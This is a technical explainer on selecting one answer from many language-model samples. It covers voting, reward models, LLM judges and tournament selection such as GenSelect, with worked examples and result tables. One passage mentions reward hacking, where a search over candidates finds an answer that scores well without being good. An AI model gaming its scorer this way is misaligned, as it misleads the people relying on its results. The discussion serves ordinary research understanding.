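# Selecting one answer from many samples: reward models, judges and tournaments, and how they go wrong

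## What does it mean to pick one answer from many samples?

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are pieces about a word long or shorter. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at an early word and reach different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, and higher settings make the others more likely to be picked. Developers can add further variation by changing the prompting method or the model between calls (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*). *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) represents a model as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses,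 so a single answer is one draw from that distribution.

Asking a model the same question several times lets you choose among its answers, provided you have some way to choose well. The procedure usually called best-of-n samples n answers to one question and returns the one that ranks highest by some measure. The model that produces the answers is the generator, each answer is a candidate, and whatever picks one is the selector, which can be another model, a series of comparisons or a count of votes. In symbols, the generator draws y₁ to yₙ independently for a prompt x, a scoring function r gives each a score r(x, yᵢ), and the procedure returns the candidate with the highest score.

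*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, gives an early description of the procedure in an appendix, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning: sample N summaries, score each with a model of human preferences, and keep the top one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made it the main method. A second model, the verifier, ranked 100 solutions to each school math problem, and the gain was about the same as from a thirtyfold increase in model size. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) then applied the procedure to paragraph-length answers that a model had researched on the web, with N set to 4, 16 or 64.

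Commercial systems also use parallel computation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning parallel computation done while the model answers rather than during training. This could refer to best-of-n or to a system that merges several drafts into one. OpenAI tested the Pro version separately in certain cases because it judged that the setting could materially change the risks.

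### What more samples add

Suppose a generator gets a question right in 20% of its samples. The chance that sixteen samples are all wrong is 0.8^16, a little under 3%, so the set contains at least one right answer about 97% of the time. But picking one of the sixteen at random still gives a right answer only 20% of the time, the same as sampling once. Any improvement from 20% toward 97% has to come from the selector.

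The 97% is an instance of pass@n, the share of questions for which at least one of n candidates is right. No selector can beat it, because a selector can only return an answer that is in the set. For a single question with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a harder question, with p = 10%, for which fifty samples contain a right answer 99.5% of the time. Each additional sample adds less than the one before. At p = 20%, two samples reach 36%, four reach 59%, eight reach 83% and sixteen reach 97%, and each doubling also doubles the compute used for generation.

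The formula holds for a single question but misleads when applied to the average success rate over a test. Suppose a generator solves half the questions on a test 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is 20%, but its pass@16 is just under 50%. Real tests look more like this. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which calls pass@n "coverage", reports that a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the issues in a software benchmark with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. The remaining 44% must have had success rates close to zero.

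How much a larger n helps also depends on how varied the candidates are. Cobbe and colleagues found by trial that a temperature of zero worked best for generating one answer and 0.7 for generating a hundred. The model that is best at answering once may also be the wrong generator for best-of-n. When they trained the generator for longer on the same problems, its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising slowly, but the share of problems it solved at least once in a hundred attempts fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its samples covered less of the space of possible solutions. They stopped after two passes through the training data.

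When a computer can check answers directly, as with formal proofs or code that comes with tests, a rise in pass@n directly improves performance. Otherwise, the answer has to be selected by estimate, usually with a majority vote or a reward model. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that both methods levelled off beyond several hundred samples while pass@n kept rising. The reason to try them anyway, given by Cobbe and colleagues, is that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one, which is plausible for school arithmetic but less obviously true of a legal opinion.

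### Measuring a selector

Two numbers describe how well a selector does its job, and Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, treats them as the ones that matter for deployment. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the selector picks the best candidate. Recovery is the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

recovery = (quality of chosen answer − quality of random choice) ÷ (quality of best candidate − quality of random choice)

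Each term is an average over all test questions. A selector that does as well as chance scores 0%, a perfect one scores 100%, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0%.

Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages about 0.74, so perfect selection adds about 0.16. A selector that gives all four the same score is still choosing at random and recovers none of that gain. One that picks the best candidate half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, averages 0.795 and recovers 33% of the gain. One that always picks the second-best gets 0.70, which is worse than random choice, so its recovery is negative, at about −27%.

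If the four qualities are instead 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.30, the random average is still 0.74, but always taking the second-best answer now recovers about 94% of the gain, even though its top-1 accuracy is zero. Unlike top-1 accuracy, recovery depends on how much worse the chosen answer is than the best one. The calculation is simpler when answers are only right or wrong. In the earlier example, a selector that is right 60% of the time recovers 40 of the 77 available percentage points, or 52%.

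Both examples also show that if the candidates are nearly identical, even perfect selection adds almost nothing, and the money spent on extra samples is wasted.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the selection method that needs the least compute. It takes only the final answer from each candidate, ignoring the rest of the solution, and returns the answer that occurs most often.

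One competition problem used in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20, with rotations and reflections counted as different. The answer is 56. An easy mistake is to fix the 7 in one place, count 8 arrangements, and forget that the 7 could be in any of seven places. If sixteen samples give 56 six times, 8 three times, and seven other numbers once each, the vote returns 56 even though ten of the samples are wrong, because majority voting picks the most common answer whether or not most samples agree on it.

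*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) puts this into a theorem. Let p₁ be the probability that one sample gives the right answer and pₖ the probability of each wrong answer. If p₁ is larger than every pₖ, the vote over N samples picks the right answer with probability at least

1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²)

Voting can make a generator that is usually wrong almost always right, as long as its errors are scattered. For example, if a generator is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over sixteen wrong answers at 5% each, the bound guarantees that the vote is right at least 89% of the time with 100 samples and more than 99.9% of the time with 200.

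If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on the wrong one. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example in which the right answer has a probability of 45% and a single wrong answer 46%. The chance that the vote succeeds falls to zero as the number of samples grows, but slowly, because the gap is so small. With a hundred samples, the two answers win almost equally often. With ten thousand, the right one still wins roughly one vote in seven, and by about a hundred thousand it practically never wins. When the gap is wide, the vote starts to fail reliably with far fewer samples. Suppose the generator answers the circle problem with 8, which is wrong, in 40% of its samples and with 56, which is right, in 20%. Sixteen samples will include at least one 56 about 97% of the time, but the vote will usually reject it.

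Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it works when the possible answers are few or short, as in multiple-choice tests and numerical problems. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) points out that a plain vote counts two wordings of the same answer as different answers, and that it passes over an answer that the model gave high probability if few samples reached it. Its method represents each answer as a point in a space of meanings and estimates the centre of those points. This helps most when the right answer comes in many wordings, and it reduces to ordinary voting when there is only one. Plain voting cannot choose among essays or summaries, because no two samples match and every candidate gets one vote. *ModeX* (2026) tries to find the most typical text by building a graph over the candidates, though the most typical text is not necessarily the best.

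A selector that scores the text itself avoids the counting problem. When Nakano and colleagues had a trained model rank 64 long answers, human raters preferred the top-ranked one to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time.

### Three families of selector

Selection methods other than voting differ mainly in how many candidates they evaluate at once. Suppose the circle problem has four candidates, three with the final answer 8 and one with 56, and a vote would pick the wrong answer.

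Pointwise scoring scores each candidate separately and picks the one with the highest score. The scorer may be a reward model, which is trained to rate an answer's quality with a number, or an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to assess other models' answers in text. In the circle problem, a solution that ends in 8 has the right forbidden pairs and the right arrangements around the 7, and goes wrong only in its last line, so it may score the same as the correct solution or close to it. The score is also only a proxy reward, a substitute for the true reward, which is the quality the user wants. Length can inflate the score (verbosity bias), and a search through many candidates can turn up one that scores well without being good (reward hacking).

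Single-prompt selection puts all four candidates, or a large group when there are more, into one prompt and asks an LLM judge to pick the best. The judge can then compare the conflicting answers, 8 and 56. Because 56 is seven times 8, the comparison points to the seven places where the 7 could stand. However, the prompt is longer, and a candidate's place in the list can affect its chances of being picked (position bias).

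Tournament selection compares candidates two at a time and uses the results of many comparisons to pick a winner. Guan and Du give an example in which five LLM judges compare a solution ending in 8 with one ending in 56, each judging a different aspect. Four preferred the solution ending in 56 because the other had neglected rotations, and the fifth, which checked units, found no difference. Guan and Du think a judge that reads only the faulty solution could miss the error, but that it becomes obvious beside a correct count. One match, chosen to illustrate their own method, is weak evidence for that. In a knockout among the four candidates, the solution ending in 56 would have to win twice, and a single wrong verdict would eliminate it.

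## How do reward models and judges score an answer on its own?

In pointwise scoring, a model reads a question and one candidate answer and returns a number. Developers can train a model for this on people's preferences between answers, train one to recognise correct solutions, or ask a general language model for a score. A score of 0.9 means something different from each of these scorers, which matters whenever you use the scores for anything other than picking the highest.

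### Training on pairs of answers

The training data for the most common kind of reward model contains no scores. Each example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a labeller preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, r. Training then needs a formula that links two such numbers to a preference, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a beats b at p(a) ÷ (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

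P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Training minimizes the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected). If the model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, so P is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, P would be 18% and the loss 1.70. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − P, so the wrong ordering leads to an adjustment more than four times as large as the right one. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change the model.

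The labels record only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term to the loss for how strongly the labeller preferred the winner, but the Llama 3 team dropped it because it helped less and less. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that the reward model also learns any other feature that predicts a preference, including length and formatting.

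Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. If we add 100 to both scores, they become 102 and 100.5, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss on any training example, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A reward model may therefore score every answer to one question at around 5 and every answer to another at around −2, even if the two sets are equally good. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares candidates for one prompt, but the training provides no basis for a rule such as "return the answer only if it scores above 2". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such uses need an extra calibration step to convert scores into probabilities.

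### Scoring solutions and steps

For questions with a right answer, developers can train a reward model without pairs. An outcome reward model learns from single solutions, each labeled 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built for school mathematics was the first outcome reward model, though the name came later. After every token, it estimates the probability p that the final answer will be correct. The loss is −log p for a right solution and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. To score a finished solution, you combine the estimates for its tokens, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest.

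Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the result is meant to have the same meaning for every prompt. The labels are also easy to produce, since a program can compare final answers. But a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets a label of 1 at every token, even in the faulty steps.

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead. The training labels usually mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, regardless of whether the final answer is right. The way the step scores are combined can change which candidate wins. For example, if one candidate's four steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another's all score 0.7, the first has the higher average, 0.74 to 0.70, even though its third step is probably wrong, while the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 to 0.2. In the circle problem, the faulty solution goes wrong only in its last line, so an average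 over many good steps could hide the error that a minimum would expose.

Step labels are expensive if people have to write them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, generated them automatically. They sampled many solutions to each training question. If a step in a solution with a wrong final answer matched nothing in any of the successful solutions, they labelled it and everything after it as wrong. This method can penalise a valid step for being unusual.

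### Verifiers that reason in text

The reward models above turn a candidate straight into a number, without writing anything. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a language model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. Because the verdict is just another word, the model can write out a check of the solution first. The written check may itself contain mistakes, so they sampled 32 of them for each candidate and averaged the results:

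score = (1/32) × Σᵢ P("Yes" | question, candidate, check i)

In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and takes three streaming services. One costs $10 a month, and the other two cost $10 each, with a 20% discount when bundled. The candidate answer treated $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and got the wrong saving. A conventional reward model scored the answer 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the bundle, found the error and scored the answer 0.0015.

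That example was hand-picked, but the verifier also improved results overall. Selecting answers with it raised the share of school mathematics problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on school problems, it also raised results on harder competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the checks used as training data and showed it a correct solution to each problem, which makes errors much easier to find.

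### Judges that give marks

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt specifies what to look for and the form of the verdict, which may be pass or fail, a mark out of 7 as in mathematical olympiads, or a mark out of 100. The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the verdicts. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one model three prompts for judging 204 competition proofs. With the most lenient prompt, it passed 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it passed were correct. With the strictest, it passed 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it passed were correct.

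Training the judge on graded proofs largely removed the difference between prompts. But it barely improved the judge's precision (the share of passed solutions that are right) on problems with a numerical answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge had mostly learned to notice flaws in presentation, such as a missing justification, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

Two earlier studies found that marking proofs out of 7 selected better proofs than marking them pass or fail, but Mahdavi and colleagues saw no consistent advantage when the aim was to pick a correct proof. The finer marks helped mainly in finding the best of several incorrect proofs. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result on that set by more than three percentage points.

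Averaging the marks a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, produces a finer score with less computation. Before it writes a mark, a language model assigns a probability to every possible mark, but the text shows only one of them. Suppose the judge gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely mark is 7 for both, so they tie, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.2. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average with the most likely mark in 120 settings and found the average more accurate in 92. On reasoning questions, with each answer marked separately from 1 to 9, averaging raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for a small Llama model.

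Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to explain its mark before giving it usually lowered accuracy when they used the average. This doesn't necessarily contradict the work on generative verifiers, because the set-ups differ. Three of their four judges were general-purpose models, and all four wrote a single explanation. A single explanation tends to commit the model to one mark and remove the spread that makes the average informative. Sampling 32 checks restores some of that spread.

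### Repeating the marks

If a judge returns only text, you can have it mark the same answer many times and average the marks. Random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of marks, so the average of 48 independent marks varies about a seventh as much as a single mark. In Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments on proofs, selection improved up to about 32 judgements per proof and then levelled off.

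*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad chose its proofs. Three versions of one model each gave every finalist proof sixteen marks out of 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average of the 48 marks. The entry scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal threshold.

Averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share. The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both put its total at about 32 points. That was two points too high, and the whole excess came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. In tests on other problems, Moshkov and colleagues found a proof that passed all 24 checks, eight by each version of the model, even though a counterexample refuted its conclusion. A year earlier,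 Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 proofs that all contained serious errors, and that taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem.

A system can also use pass/fail verdicts to decide when to stop searching for a better candidate. The rule for combining the verdicts then matters more than their number. NVIDIA's system stopped only if all sixteen verdicts were favourable. On a test set of 300 proofs, weighted towards difficult cases, this rule accepted 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring twelve favourable verdicts out of sixteen would have accepted 25% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 31% of the correct ones. The strict rule suited this system because it could keep searching, and rejected proofs stayed available for later rounds. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026)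 reports the same trade-off between unanimous and majority verdicts. It also reports that the best cheap open-weight judges matched frontier models on pass/fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost.

### From scores to a choice

The simplest way to use the scores is to return the highest-scoring candidate. This works for any kind of answer, but it relies on a single score, which may be far too high.

When candidates end in a short final answer, their scores can be combined with voting. Weighted majority voting, which Li and colleagues called a voting verifier, adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions to the circle problem end in 8 and score 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, while the one ending in 56 scores 0.9. A plain vote returns 8, but the weighted vote returns 56, by 0.9 to 0.75. If the three wrong solutions had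 scored 0.5 each, the weighted vote would have returned 8, by 1.5 to 0.9, while picking the highest-scoring candidate would still have returned the correct answer, 56.

Li and colleagues compared the three rules on school mathematics problems, with 100 candidates per problem from each of three OpenAI models of the time. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Generator | Majority vote | Highest score | Weighted vote |
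|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

For the strongest generator, picking the highest-scoring answer did far worse than a plain vote that ignored the scores, but weighting the votes by score improved on the plain vote. On puzzles about family relationships, the verifier was so good that the highest-scoring answer and the weighted vote both reached 95.9%, compared with 43.8% for a plain vote.

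Using newer models, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, also found that weighted voting worked better in mathematics than taking the highest score. But a weighted vote depends on the scorer, which may be weak on unfamiliar material. In their test on 256 competition problems with 64 candidates each, selection with a large mathematical reward model solved 66.8%, slightly less than the 68.4% of a plain vote. They attributed this to differences between the candidates and the reward model's training data. A reasoning model that gave each solution a Yes or No reached 69.1%. These gaps amount to only a few problems.

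Weighted voting can also give arbitrary results with Bradley-Terry scores, because adding a constant to every score makes no difference in training but can change the winner. If three candidates ending in 8 score 1.0 each and one ending in 56 scores 2.5, then 8 wins by 3.0 to 2.5. Subtracting 1 from every score makes 56 win by 1.5 to 0. Weighted voting should therefore use scores with a meaningful zero, such as probabilities of being correct.

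### Leading reward models in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent reward models still use the 1952 Bradley-Terry formula. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more of it using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Reward models then filtered the rest. In a trial of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by people.

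Liu and colleagues' best model averaged 88.6 across seven benchmarks, most of which test whether the better answer gets the higher score. The best earlier open model, almost nine times its size, averaged 73.8. In addition to 26 million good pairs, Liu and colleagues trained their best model on discarded pairs with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels swapped, and the scores went up.

The main alternative is the reasoning reward model, which writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict, often after reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, also taught their judge to check calculations by writing and running code. Even when this judge scores answers separately, it is trained on comparisons, and it gets the reward for correctness only if it gives the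 better answer the higher score.

Each design does better on some tasks. On a benchmark of difficult judgements, the best Skywork model scored 79.9% on knowledge questions, against 67.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting. On coding, o3-mini scored 100% and the Skywork model 85.7%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found a similar split for long answers, with conventional reward models ahead overall but generative ones better on mathematical reasoning. Some developers now combine the two designs, as in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), or use written reasoning only when the model is uncertain, as in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026).

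### Cost, and the missing comparison

Scoring sixteen candidates separately takes sixteen calls to the scorer, while comparing every pair would take 120. The sixteen calls can run at the same time. Adding a seventeenth candidate takes one more call and doesn't change the existing scores. Each call contains only one candidate, so the order of the candidates cannot affect the result. But if the scorer marks each candidate 32 times, sixteen candidates need 512 calls, and with a judge that reasons at length this can take more compute than generating the candidates did.

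The scorer has no access to the other answers, so it cannot detect that one solution to the circle problem ends in 8 and another in 56. It also has to apply the same standard in every call, so that a 6 means the same for every candidate. Liu and colleagues considered pointwise scoring more effective in general, but when labelling their own data they had labellers compare answers in pairs, because they could not hold people and several language models to a shared standard.

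## How does a judge choose when it sees all the answers at once?

In single-prompt selection, the judge reads all the candidates together and picks a winner instead of scoring each one. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) described an early version from Google in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They put eight candidates in a prompt and asked the model for the most consistent one rather than the correct one, because they expected agreement to be easier to judge than quality. In effect, the model takes a majority vote, even on text where a program cannot count matching answers.

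Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 90.2% of school mathematics problems this way and 90.4% with an ordinary vote. On open-ended questions that test truthfulness, where an ordinary vote is impossible, the method chose a truthful answer 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random choice. But accuracy on school mathematics fell when the prompt held sixteen candidates, perhaps because the model handled long prompts poorly and miscounted. The method also shares the main weakness of voting. If most solutions to the circle problem end in 8, a judge looking for consistency will probably pick one of them, even if 8 is wrong.

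### The GenSelect prompt

GenSelect, which NVIDIA published in July 2025, asks for the best solution instead. Toshniwal and colleagues gave a reasoning model the problem and a numbered list of solutions, with instructions to work in stages:

1. Group the solutions by final answer, explain any contradictions between the answers, and discard solutions with clear errors.
2. Check the remaining solutions for accuracy, logical order, completeness and special cases.
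3. Compare those that survive for efficiency, clarity and robustness.
4. End with the number of the best solution.

A program reads that number and returns the matching candidate. Grouping the candidates by final answer shows the judge how many reached each answer, as a vote would, along with the reasoning behind it. The third stage considers style, but if all the remaining solutions have the same final answer, choosing by style cannot affect whether that answer is right.

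The judge needs no extra training, and in the main experiments the same model wrote the solutions and chose among them.

### Fitting the candidates into a prompt

Everything the judge reads and writes has to fit into its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. The limit is 40,960 tokens for QwQ-32B, the open-weight reasoning model that Toshniwal and colleagues used most. Together, full solutions from reasoning models quickly exceed it. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, an earlier NVIDIA paper by Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), reports an average of about 11,200 tokens per solution for one model, so sixteen solutions would take up roughly 180,000 tokens.

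In both papers, the judge therefore sees summaries of the solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from including the full reasoning. Reasoning models already end with their own summary, but Moshkov and colleagues noticed that it could be just the answer, which leaves a judge nothing to compare. They had a second model write four new summaries of each solution, discarded any that changed the final answer, and kept the longest of the rest. Sixteen summaries capped at 2,048 tokens each take up at most 32,768 tokens, which would leave about 8,000 in QwQ-32B's window for the problem, the instructions and the judge's reasoning.

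For more than sixteen candidates, GenSelect uses a knockout between groups. With 64 candidates, the judge picks a winner from each of four groups of sixteen, then picks one of the four winners. That takes five comparisons in two rounds. A knockout between pairs takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, and each comparison may involve long reasoning.

Toshniwal and colleagues tried four group sizes on the same sets of 64 candidates. The accuracy figures are percentages of problems solved.

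| Group size | Comparisons | Rounds | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 72.1 | 73.4 |

Group size made almost no difference to accuracy. A larger group makes each decision harder, but a good solution has to be chosen fewer times, and the two effects may cancel out. For these problems, the advantage of putting many solutions in one prompt was that it saved computation.

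### Results on competition problems

In GenSelect's main experiment, a large reward model did slightly worse than a plain vote. The experiment used 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and HMMT, two American math competitions, and QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each. A solution picked at random was right 60.0% of the time, and at least one of the 64 was right for 85.2% of the problems, so a selector could gain at most 25.2 percentage points over a random pick. The last column gives the share of that gain each selector achieved.

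| Selector | Problems solved (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 68.4 | 33 |
| QwQ-32B, judging each solution separately | 69.1 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B, GenSelect once | 72.1 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B, GenSelect eight times with a vote | 73.4 | 53 |

The most informative comparison is between the two ways of using QwQ-32B, because the model and the solutions are the same. Comparing solutions beat judging them separately by three percentage points, or about eight problems. It also took only five calls per problem, while judging them separately took at least 64. Pairs did as well as groups of sixteen, so the gain seems to come from comparing solutions at all, rather than from seeing many together. Even the best result achieved only just over half of the possible gain.

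Repeating the selection eight times and voting on the winners' answers added 1.3 points. More repeats may not help much. In a separate test with groups of eight, 32 repeats with the solutions in random order reached 73.0%. In the same test, GenSelect raised accuracy on the HMMT problems from 64.3% with a plain vote to 70.4%, but it solved one fewer of the 30 AIME 2025 problems than the vote did.

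### Selecting or sampling more

The computation spent on selection could instead be used to sample more candidates. Toshniwal and colleagues compared sampling 2N solutions and taking a vote with sampling N solutions and running GenSelect N times, which takes roughly the same computation.

| Model and use of computation | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, more samples | 82.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
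| DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect | 82.4 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| QwQ-32B, more samples | 66.4 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| QwQ-32B, GenSelect | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.9 |

For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the stronger model, voting with extra samples was about as good as selection when N was 4, differing by a single problem. Beyond that, voting stopped improving, with 84.4% accuracy at both 16 and 32 samples. Selection kept improving because it could pick right answers that were in the minority. However, selection usually takes longer, since the judge can start only when all the solutions are finished, while extra samples can run alongside the first ones.

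### Training a model to select

Moshkov and colleagues had already trained models for this task in April 2025. They assembled sets of 2 to 16 solution summaries, with at least one right and one wrong solution in each set, and had QwQ-32B choose one from each. They trained their models on the roughly 565,000 correct choices out of a million. QwQ-32B's reasoning about a set could be as long as an original solution, so they trained their models to write only a short summary of the comparison. In early tests, this lowered accuracy by 1–2%.

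With a 32-billion-parameter model, selection solved 15.7% of the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, while a vote over the same 64 solutions solved 12.5%. Moshkov and colleagues won the AI Mathematical Olympiad's second Progress Prize by solving 34 of 50 problems, but they left selection out of their entry because of the time limit.

They also found that selection became unstable with more than 32 candidates, when the prompt could no longer hold them all. They had the judge choose from eight random sets of sixteen, and took the most common answer among its choices. If only one of 64 solutions is right, it will appear in about two of those sets, so even a judge that always recognised it would give it only about two votes. In GenSelect's knockout, by contrast, the judge reads every candidate in the first round, and each winner goes on to the next round.

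Small models need this kind of training more than large ones do. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever it chose a correct solution. They took problems that the model solved less than half the time, and built sets in which at least one solution was right but no more than half were. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when selecting from eight solutions written by the untrained model. Voting does not apply to LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

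| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 37.9 | 25.0 | 33.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | – |
| 1.7B model, untrained | 48.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 65.0 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B model, untrained | 65.8 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| At least one of eight right | 70.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 45.6 |

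Without training, the small model was barely better than chance and far worse than a vote on the AIME problems. In mathematics, training brought it close to a model almost five times its size. The trained model beat a vote by under two points on the AIME tests and by 11 points on the HMMT, where the vote did no better than chance. The skill also carried over to solutions from stronger generators. But each mathematics test has only 30 problems, and the gains in programming were small. A version trained on code did about as well in programming, at 36.8%. Toshniwal and colleagues think this is partly because the unit tests that determined the reward can pass faulty programs and fail good ones.

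A trained model can also write the final answer instead of scoring the candidates, which in principle lets it combine good parts of several. In practice, it mostly selects one candidate's answer. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer after reading five candidates. It averaged 56.1% on five mathematics tests, against 49.7% for a vote and a ceiling of 59.7%. Nearly all of its right answers were copies of a candidate's answer. Of the remaining right answers that they checked by hand, most came from sets where a candidate had the right answer in a format that their program failed to read. The model's accuracy declined when it read as many as twenty candidates.

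The mix of training examples matters too. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write a final solution from eight candidates. Training it only on sets of candidates where the most common answer was wrong gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, hardly better than the untrained model's 44.9%. Adding half as many sets where the most common answer was right raised the score to 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for majority voting. The model gained most over voting when only a few candidates shared the most common answer.

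Wu, Chen and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (November 2026). They gave a 4-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each problem, at most three of them right. On six of ten tests, a version trained by reinforcement learning to combine the attempts did worse than the original model given a prompt and time to reason. On eight of the ten, the original model did worse after reading the attempts than when it reasoned about the problem from scratch. The researchers chose these cases to be difficult, but the result suggests that mostly wrong candidates can mislead a judge that could have solved the problem unaided.

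### Why comparing helps

Language models often overlook a mistake in a solution but can identify it when told where to look. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) argue that disagreements between candidate solutions show where to look. If two solutions agree up to the sixth line and then diverge, at least one of them probably goes wrong there.

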